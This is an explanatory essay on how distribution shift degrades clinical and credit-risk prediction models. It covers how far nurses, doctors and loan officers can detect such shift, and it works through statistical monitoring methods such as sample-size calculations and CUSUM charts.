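# Human judgment as a safeguard when clinical and financial models meet distribution shift

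## Distribution shift and what a human safeguard has to do

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to develop a predictive model and the data it receives in use. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses had reported too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

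Episodes like this one support the common reassurance that when conditions change around a model in a hospital or bank, the doctor, nurse, loan officer or risk manager will notice and step in. The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model had become less accurate. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. To judge the reassurance, we need to know whether people can notice a change, whether they can work out what it is, and whether their response is better than leaving the model alone.

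### Kinds of shift

X stands for the inputs to a model (age, blood tests, income, payment history) and Y for the outcome it predicts. The model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. This definition covers many cases, which a small example helps distinguish.

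In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 200 have a bacterial infection. A blood marker is high in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others. So 320 patients have a high reading, and 160 of them (50%) are infected. Of the 680 with a low reading, 40 (about 6%) are infected. A model fitted to this ward gives a risk of 50% for a high reading and about 6% for a low one, and it flags the patients with high readings.

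In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. The mix of inpatients at a city hospital may change in this way when it takes over rural practices. The financial counterpart is a change in who applies for credit. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how banks periodically test whether the customers they score still resemble those on whom they fitted the scorecard. Suppose high readings become twice as common on the ward. The model now flags 640 patients instead of 320, but every risk it estimates is still correct, and half of those flagged have the infection, as before.

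*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) proves that if a model's predicted risks are exactly right for every kind of case in the old data, they stay right under pure covariate shift, provided the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. Real models are only approximately right. A model that is too simple may fit common cases well and rare ones badly, so its overall accuracy falls when the rare ones become common.

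*Prevalence shift* (also called prior probability shift or label shift) is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), without a change in what cases with a given outcome look like, P(X|Y). Prevalence can differ greatly between hospitals. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from one university were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, though the patients also differed in other ways. In lending, a pure example would be a recession that raises the default rate without changing the profiles of the people who default. If infection on the ward becomes half as common, 80 of the 260 patients with high readings have the infection, so the correct risk for a high reading is now 31%, but the model still gives 50%.

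Bayes' theorem can correct the predicted risks by multiplying each patient's old odds by the ward's new odds of infection divided by its old odds. Here the ward's odds fall from 200:800 to 100:900, a factor of 0.44, which turns 50% into 31% and corrects the low readings as well. The same factor applies to every patient, but calculating it requires knowing the new prevalence. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) notes that prevalence is hard to estimate accurately in clinical practice.

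*Concept shift* means that the same inputs come to imply a different outcome, and no single factor can correct for the change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy opacities on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. If a new virus caused half of the high readings on the ward that used to come from bacterial infection, the model would still flag 320 patients, but only 80 of them would have the bacterial infection.

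Real episodes rarely involve only one kind of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* lists rising wages as covariate shift, because a model that rates people by income may slowly fail as incomes grow. If a given income also becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay, there is concept shift too. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) compares loans from 2006 and 2010, before and after the financial crisis. Lenders had become stricter, and the overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%. Yet the pre-crisis model underestimated one group's default risk in 2010, putting it at 2.4%, and the overall rate alone would not have revealed this.

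### Ranking and risk

A model can rank cases well but estimate their risks badly, or the reverse. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks. The usual measure, the AUC (also called the c-statistic or AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. On the original ward, 64% of such pairs are in the right order and 32% tie, so the AUC is 0.80. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten of the cases given a 10% risk have the outcome.

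| The ward | Patients flagged | Model's risk for them | Share with the infection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model learned it | 320 | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Covariate shift | 640 | 50% | 50% | 0.73 |
| Prevalence shift | 260 | 50% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Concept shift | 320 | 50% | 25% | 0.70 |

Prevalence shift does not change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on how the readings are distributed within the infected and uninfected groups, and those distributions stay the same. In this example, covariate shift lowers the AUC even though every predicted risk is correct. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would therefore worry about the model with correct risks and keep using the one that prevalence shift had made inaccurate.

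The same thing happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports EuroSCORE's performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, perhaps partly because better care had made surgeons more willing to operate on difficult cases. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

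Errors of this kind matter when a decision depends on a threshold. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two models of cardiovascular risk with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. If treatment began at a risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

Credit models show a similar split between ranking and calibration. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), ranking on later loans was no worse than on loans from the original period, but the Brier score, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, got worse. Ranking, measured by AUC, does not always hold up, though. The mortgage models in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) kept a high AUC through 2008,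 but it fell substantially in 2020. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that ordinary credit scores ranked borrowers much less accurately during the Great Recession.

### Noticing, diagnosing, responding

A human safeguard must first notice that something has changed. The number of alerts is a poor guide to this. In the ward, it doubles under covariate shift, where the model is right, and stays at 320 under concept shift, where the predicted risks for flagged patients are furthest off. To catch concept shift, somebody has to compare predictions with outcomes, which may take months to learn (for a loan, often longer).

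Diagnosis means finding out what has changed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For one, which predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts, the number of flagged patients per true case jumped from a monthly median of 19 to 136 in February 2021 because the hospital had begun to run the model on a much broader set of patients. Within the original group the figure was still 22, so the jump did not mean that the model had collapsed. For the other, which predicts readmission, actual readmissions may have fallen relative to predicted ones in the last year of the study. This could mean that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions or that the model was becoming outdated, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

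The response then has to beat leaving the model alone. A reasonable correction based on the wrong diagnosis can make the predictions worse. In the earlier example of the ward under covariate shift, infections rise from 200 to about 341. If a manager sees only that rise, mistakes it for prevalence shift and applies the correction from Bayes' theorem, the estimated risk will move from the correct 50% to 67% for a high reading, and from the correct 6% to 11% for a low reading.

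An *override* is a user's decision to reject a model's output or dismiss its alert in a single case. An *overlay* is an adjustment, based on judgment, to the model's output for a group of cases or a portfolio, as when a bank raises all its predicted losses on loans to hotels. Overrides help only if the user picks the right cases. Under concept shift on the ward, three flags in four are false, but a nurse who dismisses them all misses 80 of the 120 infections.

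Technical staff can also recalibrate a model (rescale its outputs), retrain it on new data, or switch it off. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) suggests recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. It examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2021 the AUC held steady, but the share of patients in the top tenth of scores who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The outcome had become rarer overall by about the same proportion, which suggests prevalence shift, though patterns of clinic visits and laboratory tests had also changed. Recalibration can lower predicted risks that are too high, but it may do little here to change which patients are chosen, because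 the score is a percentile rank, and rescaling everyone's risk without changing their order leaves the same people in the top tenth.

### Who is in a position to do what

The *front-line user* is the professional who sees the model's output on single cases: a nurse, physician, loan officer or analyst. They know things that may not be in any database, such as that the clinic has a new scanner or that applicants have started to describe their jobs differently. Davis and colleagues think that users may spot a failing tool before any performance monitor does. A second group, such as a hospital's data team or a bank's model validators, sees totals and can compare predicted with observed rates, but may not know why they differ. A third group, the managers or committees in charge, can adjust the model or turn it off. Bank guidance on "effective challenge" combines the second and third roles by calling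 for critics with enough standing to get a model changed.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of detecting shift between a governance committee, which monitors accuracy and calibration, and clinicians, who flag new documentation habits, unfamiliar kinds of patient, and models that start to overpredict or underpredict risk systematically. The last of these is hard for clinicians to notice, because systematic errors in predicted risk show up across many patients and clinicians see patients one at a time.

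The people who identify a shift do not always have the authority to correct for it. Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them. A team that had diagnosed a simple prevalence shift in such a model, and knew the right correction, might only be able to pause the model or wait for the vendor to correct it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this problem. Theory can establish what the data would reveal under stated assumptions, but not whether a busy nurse would look at them. In an experiment, the researcher creates the shift and knows the right answer, and so can measure whether a person with the model does better than the model alone. However, the setting is artificial, and participants often expect something to be wrong. Field data come from real staff under real pressure, but several things usually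 change at once, and nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. Case reports can trace who noticed what, and in which order, but they exist only where somebody noticed, so they cannot give a success rate. Official records do not fill this gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that MAUDE, the US database of problems with medical devices, has no way to register a change in a model's inputs, because such a change is not an "adverse event".

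## The argument that front-line professionals can detect shift

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2021, gives front-line clinicians an explicit role in detecting dataset shift. Its main example is the Michigan sepsis model, and one of its eight authors chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. The letter attributes the model's false alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first change suggests covariate shift and the second is concept shift, so even the people closest to the case did not fully settle which kind of shift caused the alerts.

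Most of the letter is a table of 14 questions to ask about a model, grouped by three types of change. Changes in technology include new scanners, laboratory tests and record software. Changes in population and setting include new kinds of patient, new treatments and new diseases, and changes in behavior include new billing incentives and new habits of ordering tests. Each question comes with a task for the hospital's AI governance committee and a task for front-line clinicians.

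The general advice to clinicians is to note where a model's predictions differ from their own judgment, and to consider often whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. The committee has to do its own monitoring, make reporting easy, acknowledge the concerns people raise, and act where necessary. Other writers give clinicians a smaller role. For dataset shift, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) rely on measuring performance over time and retraining periodically in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*.

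### Three rows of the table

The row on new devices includes a change in troponin tests that clinicians could hardly miss. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. As Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in the letter's *Supplement*, older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in various conditions. A model built on the old test would treat a positive result as it always had. Cardiologists would know about the change because they had to relearn what a positive result means.

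The same row has a harder example, a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It had learned to depend on the make of the scanner and the date of the order, and its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared images that matched on these features. Radiology staff would know that the hospital had bought a new scanner, but they would have no reason to think it would affect the model. The letter's solution is for them to report such changes anyway.

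Finlayson and colleagues also consider models that move to a new kind of practice, citing a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Clinicians are supposed to flag a model whose outputs look less sensible in the new setting, but staff at the second hospital have never seen the model work well, so they have nothing to compare it with. The committee can do better by first running the model without showing clinicians its output and checking how it performs.

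The row on incentives describes a change that clinicians may not see at the bedside. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while reported mortality among sepsis patients fell. Presumably these changes came mostly from the new coding, which a billing specialist would be more likely to know about than a nurse. The letter recommends that clinicians flag models that depend on diagnostic codes, but they can do this only if someone has told them what goes into each model.

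In eight of these 14 rows, clinicians only have to report a change around the model, such as a new scanner or unfamiliar patients. In most of the others, they have to judge that the model's output has gone wrong. That is much harder, and it is what people usually mean when they say that a professional will notice.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument from disagreement runs as follows:

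1. Professionals know relevant things that the model does not.
2. When a shift makes the model worse, its output starts to conflict with their judgment.
3. They can tell this conflict from the ordinary disagreements they have with the model.
4. They report it.
5. Somebody with the authority to change the model acts on the report.

The safeguard works only if all five conditions hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time.

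### Broken legs

The classic support for the claim that professionals have information the model lacks comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in a 1954 book. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

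Meehl nevertheless thought that such exceptions were rare. A broken leg is easy to confirm, and it more or less settles whether the person will go out. Few of the facts that tempt clinicians to overrule a formula are both as clear and as decisive. An impression that a patient is unusually motivated, for instance, is uncertain and may be only loosely connected to the outcome.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), recount that Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians had more information than the formula, and the formula was more accurate in almost every case. If decisive exceptions were common and clinicians recognized them, clinicians should have outperformed the formula more often. In a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in eight, and there was no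 difference in 65. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, his conclusion has stood up very well.

However, these results mostly concern exceptions in ordinary conditions, and a shift can make the exception common. One of the studies in the letter's supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did. This makes sense if doctors order a test when they are worried. Suppose the hospital adds the test to a standard bundle for every new patient. The model will give all of them a higher risk, although every doctor on the ward knows the order was routine. This is a broken-leg case that affects the whole ward, so Meehl's point about rarity is a much weaker objection here.

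Professionals may also have knowledge they cannot put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. So the first premise seems true for some professionals, at least some of the time.

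### When the judgment shifts too

It is less clear that a failing model will conflict with the professional's judgment. If both rely on the same sign, a shift can mislead both. When the new virus reaches the hypothetical ward, nurses who have learned to trust a high reading will suspect bacterial infection in the same patients the model flags, so they will see no conflict.

Grove and Meehl (1996) answer clinicians who distrust a formula because it comes from elsewhere. Clinicians also trained in different places and under different supervisors, so the "subjective equation" in each one's head may not carry over either. They add that a formula can lose some accuracy in a new clinic and still be better than the staff. If it starts out 20% more accurate than clinicians, a loss of 10% is unlikely to bring it down to their level. They make an exception for a clinic with positive reason to think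 its patients are extremely unlike those in the earlier studies, which is roughly the situation in a pandemic.

The model's output can also bias a person's judgment toward it. The last row of the letter's table cites evidence that radiologists became worse at detecting disease when they relied too much on mammogram-reading software. Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms need human supervision to watch for changes in the environment, but warn that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Professionals who have stopped forming an independent view have nothing to compare with the model's output, so they cannot notice a disagreement.

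### Telling a shift from ordinary disagreement

Even without any shift, people often disagree with models. Grove and Meehl report that in most settings human judgment and formulas disagree in "a sizable percentage of the cases". On the hypothetical ward, a nurse with perfect judgment would reject half of the flags when the model is working as intended, 69% under prevalence shift and 75% under concept shift. To detect a problem, the nurse would have to notice that they were disagreeing with the model more often. The rates under the two shifts are so close that the nurse would have difficulty telling which had happened from the frequency alone.

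When nurses and doctors disagree with a model, the cause is sometimes their own inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein cite a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, and the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently.

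Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied intuitive successes, such as those of fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert also needs enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is sound.

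A nurse who looks for sepsis comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Infection has early signs, and blood tests and the patient's progress usually show before long whether the nurse was right, although early antibiotics can make this less clear. A loan officer is much further from meeting them. Kahneman and Klein use the approval of personal loans as an example of a task where algorithms should replace human judgment, because few borrowers default and the signs are weak. Feedback is also slow, since a loan can take years to go bad, and one-sided, because an officer who turns down everyone from a struggling industry will never find out how many of them would have repaid.

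But recognizing sepsis and recognizing that a sepsis model has deteriorated are separate skills. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at only some of their tasks, such as auditors who are good with accounts receivable but less good at spotting fraud. They think this is the norm. To become skilled at recognizing a deteriorating model, a nurse would have to experience many distribution shifts and false alarms, and learn soon after each one whether the model had really got worse. Hardly any nurses get that practice, and loan officers, who may see one serious recession in a decade, get even less.

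Defenders of human oversight can still find some support in Klein, who stresses that experts can often recognize an anomalous situation, as when a physician realizes that a case fits no familiar category. Kahneman and Klein agree that this differs from knowing which of one's own intuitions are correct, which people do badly. So an experienced nurse might be right that this month's patients are unusual without knowing whether the model is wrong about them.

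### Reports and suspicions

Someone who has noticed a conflict still has to report it. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong can simply dismiss it, and that may be enough for that patient. Reporting takes extra time and mostly benefits other people, which is presumably why the letter recommends making reporting easy and letting clinicians know that the committee has registered their concern. The committee then needs the evidence to judge the report and the power to act on it.

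Defenders of the argument can reply that these objections demand too much of users, who only have to raise a suspicion of shift for others to test. The note to the letter's table supports this reply by recommending a process for staff to flag possible shifts so that the committee can review them more formally. A mistaken suspicion then leads to an unnecessary review, which is less harmful than a mistaken override that could deprive a patient of treatment.

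I think the reply is largely right, but it supports a weaker claim than the common reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful shift is present in one month out of 50, and that staff raise a concern in 60% of those months and 10% of the others. About 11% of the months with a concern would then involve a real shift, up from 2% overall. If reviews take little effort, that makes a concern a useful reason to look at the data. But staff would miss 40% of the months with a shift, and a month without a concern would still have a 0.9% chance of one, so a lack of concerns is a poor reason not to look.

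The reply works best where staff report a change they can see directly, such as a new troponin test, because they do not have to judge the model. It also depends heavily on the committee being able to test the suspicion. Grove and Meehl thought it was easy to check a formula in one's own clinic, because a trainee or a supervised clerk could tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Such a tally would often be harder for a model whose alerts change what staff do, but it does not require anyone to sense that something is wrong.

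### What the argument predicts

Each premise has consequences that researchers could observe in experiments, in hospital and bank records, or in both.

| Premise | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals know relevant things that the model does not | After a shift, their departures from the model correct more errors than they introduce | The model alone does as well as or better than the person using it |
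| A worse model conflicts with their judgment | Disagreement rises when accuracy falls, even among people who have seen the output | People follow the model into its new errors |
| They can tell this from ordinary disagreement | Concerns rise when the model gets worse, and not when it merely produces more alerts | Concerns track the number of alerts, whatever the accuracy |
| They report it | Reports arrive soon after the shift, often before routine monitoring finds it | Faults last for months on systems that many people use, without a report |
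| Somebody acts on the report | Reviews follow promptly, and the changed model does better than the old one would have | Reports sit unanswered, or the correction makes predictions worse |

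## Why a shift is hard to see from individual cases

Front-line users see one case at a time, so a surprising outcome can look like the model's mistake even when it fits the model's predictions. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, an introduction to the scores that predict death in intensive care, gives the example of 1,000 patients, each with a predicted mortality of 90%. On average 100 of them will survive, as the model predicts, but a doctor who remembers a few of those survivors may still think the model is too pessimistic.

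A model can develop errors that are visible only in totals. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Its AUC was 0.860 on the 2016 and 2017 data used to build it, and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. Meanwhile, the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A bed manager could detect this error by comparing predicted and actual daily totals, but a triage nurse could not see it in any single patient.

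### What one patient can show

In an invented example, a model flags hospital patients at high risk of dying. Before a shift, 10% of flagged patients die, and afterwards 15% do. A doctor who knows both figures, but not whether the shift has happened, sees a flagged patient die.

The likelihood ratio measures how much this death should change the doctor's mind. It is the probability of the observation if the shift has happened, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. The ratio is only 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, for a death and 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, for a survival. If the doctor initially saw a 2% chance of a shift, one death would raise that to about 3%, and one survival would lower it to about 1.9%.

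If the patients are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose the doctor sees 20 flagged patients a month, of whom an average of two die before the shift and three after it. A month with three deaths and 17 survivals gives 1.5³ × 0.944¹⁷, or about 1.3 to 1, which is still very weak evidence of a shift. By chance, three or more patients die in 32% of months before the shift, and two or fewer die in 40% of months after it.

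### How many patients it takes

We can work out how long the doctor would need by treating the problem as a statistical test. The doctor counts deaths among n flagged patients and concludes that the rate has risen if the count passes a threshold. The test is one-sided because the doctor is looking only for a rise. Suppose the doctor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real rise to 15%.

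With a death rate of p, the average number of deaths is np, and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Under the usual normal approximation, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the old average. A power of 80% puts it 0.842 standard deviations below the new one. With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, both conditions hold when

np₀ + 1.645√(np₀(1 − p₀)) = np₁ − 0.842√(np₁(1 − p₁)).

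Solving for n gives

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Here √(0.10 × 0.90) is 0.300 and √(0.15 × 0.85) is 0.357, so the numerator is 0.4935 + 0.3006 = 0.7941. Dividing by the difference of 0.05 gives 15.88, which squared is just over 252, so the doctor needs 253 patients. Among them, we would expect about 25 deaths at the old rate and 38 at the new one, with the threshold at about 33.

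At 20 flagged patients a month, this takes more than a year. A hospital that sees 1,000 a month needs about eight days. The size of the change matters even more than the number of patients, because the difference between the rates is squared:

| Death rate after the shift (10% before) | Flagged patients needed | Doctor who sees 20 a month | Hospital that sees 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,472 | More than 6 years | 6 to 7 weeks |
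| 15% | 253 | Just over a year | 8 days |
| 20% | 69 | 3 to 4 months | 2 days |

These figures are too optimistic if the doctor doesn't know that the old rate was 10%. A doctor who had to estimate both rates from experience would need about 540 patients before the shift and 540 after it, or four and a half years of cases, to achieve the same error rates.

A shift that affects only some patients is even harder to see. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide a decline in a subgroup, and that significant harm may have occurred by the time clinicians detect it. Suppose the death rate rises from 10% to 15% in only one-fifth of the flagged patients. The overall rate rises to just 11%, and the hospital would need data on 5,730 flagged patients, almost six months' worth, to detect the change. If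 it tracked the affected fifth separately, it would need only 253 patients, or five to six weeks' worth. The doctor, who sees only four such patients a month, would need more than five years to see that many.

### Outcomes that arrive late or go unrecorded

The calculation assumes that each outcome is known immediately. This is nearly true for deaths in hospital but not for loans. Suppose a bank's model predicts default within 12 months, and the default rate rises from 10% to 15%. A loan officer who approves 20 loans a month needs about 25 months to detect the change, 13 to make enough loans and 12 to see how the last of them turn out. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a month makes enough in eight days but still has to wait a year for the outcomes.

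The bank could look at missed payments in the first few months instead. It would then have to assume that early missed payments still predict default as they used to, and a recession or a payment holiday could change that.

Other outcomes occur but are missing from the data used to check the model. Davis and colleagues note that their figures for readmissions at Vanderbilt may miss patients who were readmitted to a different hospital. If more patients went elsewhere, the model would appear to overestimate risk even if it were as accurate as before.

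### When the alert changes the outcome

When staff act on a prediction, they cannot observe some of the outcomes that would have occurred otherwise. If a doctor treats a patient because of an alert and the patient lives, nobody knows whether the patient would have died without treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent some of the predicted episodes. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. Models that prompt more effective treatment may therefore look less accurate.

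In the running example, treatment could hide the shift completely. Suppose the alerts lead to treatment that prevents one death in three. The death rate among flagged patients falls from 10% to 6.7%, so the model seems to overestimate risk. If a shift then raises the risk without treatment to 15%, the observed rate with treatment is 10%, which matches the model's prediction. Anyone comparing predictions with deaths would then conclude that the model is accurate, although it now underestimates the risk without treatment.

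The opposite error can occur when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, but radiotherapy helps these patients most. Without it they die even sooner, and the model ranks patients' survival more accurately than before. In the simple setting they analyze, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for choosing treatment, because using it has not changed any outcomes.

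Checking the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment can mislead, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Doctors tend to treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the untreated group consists mostly of low-risk patients, and its makeup changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Measures such as the AUC can then change even if the model is as good as before.

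It is safer to compare untreated patients who had the same predicted risk at different times. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. It can also work if doctors use other information, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. The bias could change if doctors became better at picking out the sickest patients. And if they treated everyone the model flagged, there would be no untreated high-risk patients to compare.

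Retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions have altered can make matters worse. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives one kind of patient a 9% chance of survival, so the hospital denies them a treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body. They die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarizes a simulation with 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which retraining could help at first but later make performance deteriorate further. The researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients the predictions affected. An analyst who sees only the outcomes cannot tell when a doctor acted on an alert, though the doctor may remember.

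### Adding up weak evidence with a CUSUM chart

When outcomes are reliable, each patient provides only weak evidence of a shift, but the evidence accumulates. The test above needs a fixed number of patients and a starting date, but nobody knows in advance when a shift will begin. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead updates the evidence after every patient. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and hospitals later adopted it to monitor surgical results.

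For the flagged patients, it works as follows:

1. Give each outcome a score equal to the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A death scores +0.405 and a survival −0.057. Using logarithms means that scores add where likelihood ratios would multiply.
2. Start the sum at zero and add the score of each new patient.
3. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If it rises above a chosen limit, raise an alarm and investigate.

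If a death is followed by three survivals and another death, the sum rises to 0.41, falls to 0.23 and rises to 0.64. About seven survivals offset the increase from one death. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero at the old death rate, when there are nine survivals for every death, but tends to climb at the new rate, when there are fewer than six.

*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, explains that the reset in the third step makes a deterioration show up quickly, even after a run of good results. Without the reset, 100 survivals in a row would push the sum down to −5.7, and it would take the points from 14 deaths to bring it back to zero.

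The limit determines how often there are false alarms and how long a real shift goes undetected. By a standard approximation, a limit of 3 gives an alarm about 180 patients after the shift, on average, and one false alarm per 1,730 patients if nothing has changed. The doctor would take nine months to detect the shift and have a false alarm about every seven years. The hospital would detect the shift in five or six days, but have a false alarm about every seven weeks. If it raised the limit to 5, it would take about ten days to detect the shift and have a false alarm only every 15 months.

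The right limit depends on how much harm a missed shift would do. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts monitoring to detect a change in performance with monitoring to minimize exposure to a faulty model. A hospital with the second aim might accept more false alarms.

A monitoring chart can give an alarm even when nothing has changed. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used a chart to review 2005 births at a hospital in Bristol, England, counting babies with a low Apgar score, a measure of a newborn's condition, five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers the rate had been 0.60%, and the chart was set to detect a 50% rise in the odds. It gave an alarm at the 755th birth, after seven babies with low scores, and another at the 1,387th, after six more. But the chart's settings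 would produce a false alarm about every 1,730 births, and there were 1,966 that year, so one alarm would not have been surprising even without a change. Sibanda and Sibanda stress that an alarm does not reveal the cause of a change, and that investigators should begin by checking the data.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect a change in one person's cases if the change is large enough. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) chart nerve injuries after thyroid operations by a single surgeon, with alarms at the 57th and 192nd operations. Their method also adjusts each score for the patient's risk, so a death in a very sick patient counts for less than one in a healthy patient. But they warn that surgeons without statistical training may find a CUSUM hard to interpret.

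Feng and colleagues used a similar chart to track a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart gave an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually.

### When one case is enough

Some observations are so unlikely without a shift that a single case is strong evidence of one. Suppose something normally happens in 1 of every 10,000 cases, but in 1 of every 20 after a shift. Seeing it once favors a shift by 500 to 1, which would raise the probability of a shift from 2% to 91%. Three kinds of observation can provide evidence nearly this strong.

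The simplest case is an impossible input, such as a body temperature of 98.6 degrees Celsius, which is a Fahrenheit reading in the wrong field. One such record might be a typing mistake, but if the next patient's record has the same error, the hospital's software has probably started to send the wrong units.

The first confirmed case of a new disease proves that the patient population has changed. For example, a model built on data from before 2020 cannot have learned from patients with COVID-19. But one case does not show how the model will perform on such patients, or whether there will be enough of them to affect its overall accuracy.

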